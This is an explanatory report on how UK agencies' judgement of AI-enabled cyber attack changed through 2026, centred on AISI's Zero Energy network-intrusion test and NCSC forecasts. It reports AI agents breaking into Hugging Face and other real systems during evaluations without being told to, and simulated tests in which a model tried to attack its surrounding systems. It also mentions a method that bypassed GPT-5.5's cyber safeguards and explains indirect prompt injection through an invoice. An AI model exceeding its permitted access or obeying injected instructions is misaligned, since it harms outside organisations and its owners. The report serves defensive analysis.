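An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or a larger budget. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it. AISI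 has not published a time for human attackers.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI highlighted that the models carried out "original and experimental security research", which it had never seen in its ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is the closest any test has come to showing that AI can produce new techniques, and AISI said the behaviour supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. But AISI was comparing the models with earlier ones. Skilled human intruders also experiment and build tools, so behaviour that is new in an AI may still lead to kinds of attack that defenders already know.

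Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Most importantly, a mistake in the setup gave the models access to internal systems from the start. They still had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an intruder who has already taken over one machine. The test is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but better evidence about lateral movement, for which the NCSC had forecast minimal uplift or none.

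The network also had no security team to notice the intrusion and respond. A median run lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to act, and Irregular's flat scores for evasion suggest that these models have improved less at avoiding notice than at some other skills. This is less reassuring for a company with no one watching its network overnight, as might be true of the furniture maker.

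The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which could have helped or hindered the models. Thesis9 notes that such a network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. Zorz lists two more conditions that probably helped the models: AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security fixes. However, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

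Zero Energy seriously weakens the claim that moving through a network requires a human expert, though it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could rob a well-run company. The hypothetical gang in the previous section had a way into 200 networks but enough skilled people for only 30. At $168 per network, working through the other 170 would cost about $29,000. The true figure could be much higher, because real networks would be messier and some would have defenders, but the gang would be paying for computing instead of looking for experts to hire.

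Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking an exploit-writing test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security. It later built simulated tests to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that breaks into a company without being told to is a new kind of attacker, even if it uses only old techniques.

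### Who gets the ability, and when

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse harmful requests, monitors their use, and reserves more permissive versions for approved security specialists. In tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI testers had earlier found one method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

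None of these controls is reliable for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals and the developer can't ban users or take the model back. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and did about as well on the ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI is less confident in the range comparison because it rests on few tests. Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with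 either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far.

If the same delay held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. This is a simple extrapolation from a handful of models, and AISI warned that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, open-weight models were still far from Zero Energy's level. On The Last Ones, which has a planted route and no defenders, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

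The length of the delay affects who benefits. While only closed models have the ability, it mainly benefits approved defenders and any attackers who can get around the safeguards or build comparable models themselves, which favours well-funded states. An open-weight model of the same strength would also help the less-skilled criminals for whom the NCSC's 2024 table predicted no uplift in lateral movement.

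## How the official judgement has changed, and whether it still holds

In November 2026 the NCSC still held that AI had given attackers no new methods, but its view of how much damage the old methods could do had changed a great deal since January 2024. It was now writing about a revolution, though its chief had earlier called AI's effect "evolutionary". On 1 December it told organisations to reassess their cyber risk.

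### From "evolution" to "step change"

The first revision came in May 2025, when the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions through "evolution and enhancement of existing TTPs, rather than creating novel threat vectors". A threat vector is a route by which an attack reaches its victim. The central judgement had no probability attached in 2024. The new wording, "highly likely", leaves a 10 to 20% chance that the judgement is wrong.

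The NCSC's reasoning had changed more than its wording. In 2024 it expected finding flaws and writing exploits to keep depending on human experts. Fifteen months later it expected AI's most significant contribution to come from this work. It still thought that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential, but it judged it almost certain that most other groups would concentrate on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and expected that skilled people would still have to be involved.

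In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the alliance as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what the transformation would consist of. By then software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

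The NCSC wrote in an October blog post that "a revolution is underway at the intersection of AI and cyber security". The post introduced a research agenda and used "revolution" to cover defence as well as attack, so it didn't formally reverse the 2024 judgement. But the NCSC probably wouldn't have chosen that word if it were committed to calling AI's effect on the threat "evolutionary".

In November, the NCSC published an annual review and a new assessment looking ahead to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He said this was "not because AI has invented new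 ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable", as The Straits Times reported in *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

Three weeks later the rise seemed to have begun. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described attackers running AI agents with software originally meant for authorised security testing. The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked. They were just faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC's chief technology officer quoted this passage in his newsletter and remarked in the same issue that a "fundamental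 shift is underway" (Whitehouse, *CTO at NCSC Summary*, 2026).

Then AISI published the Zero Energy results, and the NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The text was more cautious than the title. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as warning against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards.

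These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Cameron made two claims in 2024, that AI enhanced existing threats and that it did not transform the risk. Horne in effect dropped only the claim that AI did not transform the risk.

### How the forecasts have done

The table scores seven forecasts from the two earlier assessments. Those made in 2025 run to 2027, so their verdicts are provisional.

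| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI almost certainly increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Attackers of every type took up AI, but no total separates its effect from other causes | Plausible, unproven |
| 2024: more advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | The main public cases, such as malware that queries a model, date from 2025 | Right, on public evidence |
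| 2024: sophisticated uses highly likely stay with attackers who have good training data, expertise and money | Anthropic blamed a state group for the main case of 2025, but the group used a commercial model | Right about who, wrong about what they needed |
| 2025: attackers' use of AI highly likely improves existing TTPs and creates no novel vectors | The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the agent attacks of autumn 2026 | Holding so far |
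| 2025: AI almost certainly shortens the time from disclosure to exploitation | Google reported agents that turn published fixes into exploits unaided | Very probably right |
| 2025: AI-enabled tools highly likely reach a wider range of attackers | The FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using the same agent software | Right |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Google reported an attack with no human at any stage, using flaws that already had fixes | Too cautious, unless "advanced" excludes this case |

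The last forecast is the hardest to score. The hackers in Google's report used known vulnerabilities against media and education websites, which most people would not call an advanced attack. Zero Energy was closer to one, but it was a test. A single clear case would disprove the NCSC's unqualified claim that skilled people have to "remain in the loop", but it would not show that "unlikely" was the wrong estimate, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

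Incident totals are little help in judging the forecast about volume. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in its 2025 review and 80 in its 2026 review, a fall of about 60%. That fall came in the same year that models became good at hacking, so the totals are a poor measure of AI's effect. It is unclear whether the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents between the two reviews. Such changes can affect the counts a lot, as the jump in reports in 2023 showed.

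Much also depends on which incidents one counts. Constantin reported that the 80 incidents came from 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed the NCSC's support. Yet according to Computer Weekly, Horne said the agency had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations between January and May 2026 alone. None of these figures isolates AI's effect, because better defences, a quarrel within a ransomware gang or one flaw in popular software could also change them.

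The 2026 review also covers only the period up to 31 August, just before the "marked rise" began. Even that rise may not mean more attacks overall, because AI-assisted attacks also increase when existing attackers switch to using AI.

### Whether the same defences still work

Defenders of the evolution view can point out that attackers want the same things as before and mostly get in the same ways, so the same protections should stop them. A second login check blocks an attacker with a stolen password whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email. The four familiar entry points were behind 88% of incidents at large organisations, which supports this argument, and in November 2026 the NCSC said best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

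But people have to operate these protections. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why this favours attackers. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated systems do well with such a clear signal. Defenders rarely get one, and they work on live systems, where a bad fix can cut off remote access or stop the business, so somebody has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

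The annual review was more optimistic. Martin reported that the NCSC expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their networks and can monitor and change them, but warned that this "is not a given". The two positions are compatible if Chismon is right about the next year or two and the review is right about the longer run.

The claim that attackers' goals are unchanged also has an exception. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human ordering the attack. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, so ordinary protections would probably have stopped many of them. But a forecast based on what criminals and governments want would not have predicted these intrusions.

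### When speed becomes a difference in kind

Critics of the evolution view can reply that if attacks become fast and cheap enough, it hardly matters that the techniques are old. It is hard to say how fast and cheap they would have to be. One reasonable test is whether defenders can cope by doing the same things faster or have to do something different.

By this test, the answer varies between organisations. The furniture maker can replace its monthly routine with automatic updates, so for that firm AI has sped up a familiar problem. A hospital that had to spend three weeks checking each fix before applying it to medical equipment would face a different kind of problem, because it couldn't finish those checks in an afternoon. It would have to disconnect the equipment from the internet or protect it in some other way.

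The NCSC foresaw something like this in May 2025. It thought a "digital divide" was almost certain to open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that did not. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. This forecast may prove more useful than the one about novel vectors, because it identifies who will be harmed.

So far the change is easier to see in software updates than in harm to victims. In early November Horne said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers can learn from each fix, so the updates protect organisations that install them promptly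 but put the rest at greater risk.

### What could prove the view wrong

A more philosophical complaint is that nothing could refute the evolution view. Categories such as "exploiting a public-facing application" are so broad that investigators can fit almost any attack into an existing one.

The complaint is fair against the slogan, but less fair against the NCSC's statement in November 2026 that best practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. That statement would be false if AI-run attacks regularly succeeded against organisations that had all the recommended measures in place, whatever category the attacks belonged to. A yearly count of the exceptions would make it much easier to test. The strict form of the view would also fail if defenders met a technique that needed a new category.

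The 2024 assessment was also conditional on there being no breakthrough in "transformative AI". That condition arguably held for the forecast period, which ended in 2025, because the most dramatic results came in 2026. But the NCSC's stated concern was that a breakthrough could change how attackers develop zero-day exploits. That concern now applies whether or not Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra count as "transformative AI", because both can develop such exploits without an expert.

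This makes the 2024 forecast unsuitable as evidence about 2027, though not necessarily wrong. The NCSC seems to have seen the problem early. Its May 2025 assessment omits this assumption and warns instead that "technical surprise is likely".

### When the victim's AI is the target

The May 2025 assessment also appears to contradict itself. The NCSC forecast no "novel threat vectors", then judged that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems inside organisations, and called these systems an "additional threat vector".

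Unlike the forecast, which is about attackers who use AI, the warning is about victims who use it. One technique the NCSC listed is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions that its owner never intended. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read, such as a document. If the furniture maker lets an AI assistant read incoming invoices and also make payments, a stranger could use an invoice to move the firm's money. Fraudsters have long deceived clerks, but until recently the firm had no software that they could deceive in the same way.

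The NCSC thought that attackers could already use such techniques to get through an AI system into the wider systems around it. It noted that organisations were increasingly connecting AI to their data and to the technology that runs their machinery, which gives attackers more to reach. It also warned that developers racing to release a leading model might put speed ahead of security.

Attacks of this kind are compatible with the NCSC's forecast, but they are a serious problem for the broader slogan that AI creates no new threats. They are partly a continuation of older attacks, since intruders have always hijacked powerful software inside their victims' networks. But an organisation that checks only for familiar weaknesses could easily fail to check its AI tools.

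### What changes for defenders

Both sides of this argument would give organisations much the same advice. KBY Technologies noted that the NCSC acknowledged its advice of 1 December was not new. The NCSC asked organisations to start with whatever is reachable from the internet, disconnecting anything that does not need to be there and watching the rest continuously for signs of intrusion. It also advised them to remove old systems that nobody can scan, fix or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. The next steps were stronger logins, tested backups and a rehearsed plan for responding to an attack.

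The NCSC now wants fixes on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". It also considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, even if nothing in the organisation has changed. To see why, suppose the furniture maker has an old server with a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and a break-in would cost £200,000. The expected loss is £4,000 a year, so the firm sensibly declines to spend £10,000 a year on replacing the server. If cheap AI agents raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss becomes £40,000 a year and the same decision is a mistake, even though the server and its flaws haven't changed.

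Defenders have some time to act, though not much. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test. For now, agent attacks are easy to detect, which helps organisations that monitor their systems, but the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Martin reported that the UK government has put £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

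Installing every fix within hours also carries a risk, because it leaves a firm less time to find the ones that break something. Chismon was writing about defensive AI when he suggested judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, but the same criteria are useful for fixes. An update to a web server that the firm can undo in minutes is a good candidate for automatic installation, while a change to the system that controls its machinery probably needs a person's approval. The need for this caution is a good reason to start by taking systems off the internet, since a machine that outsiders cannot reach directly can usually wait a little longer for its fix.
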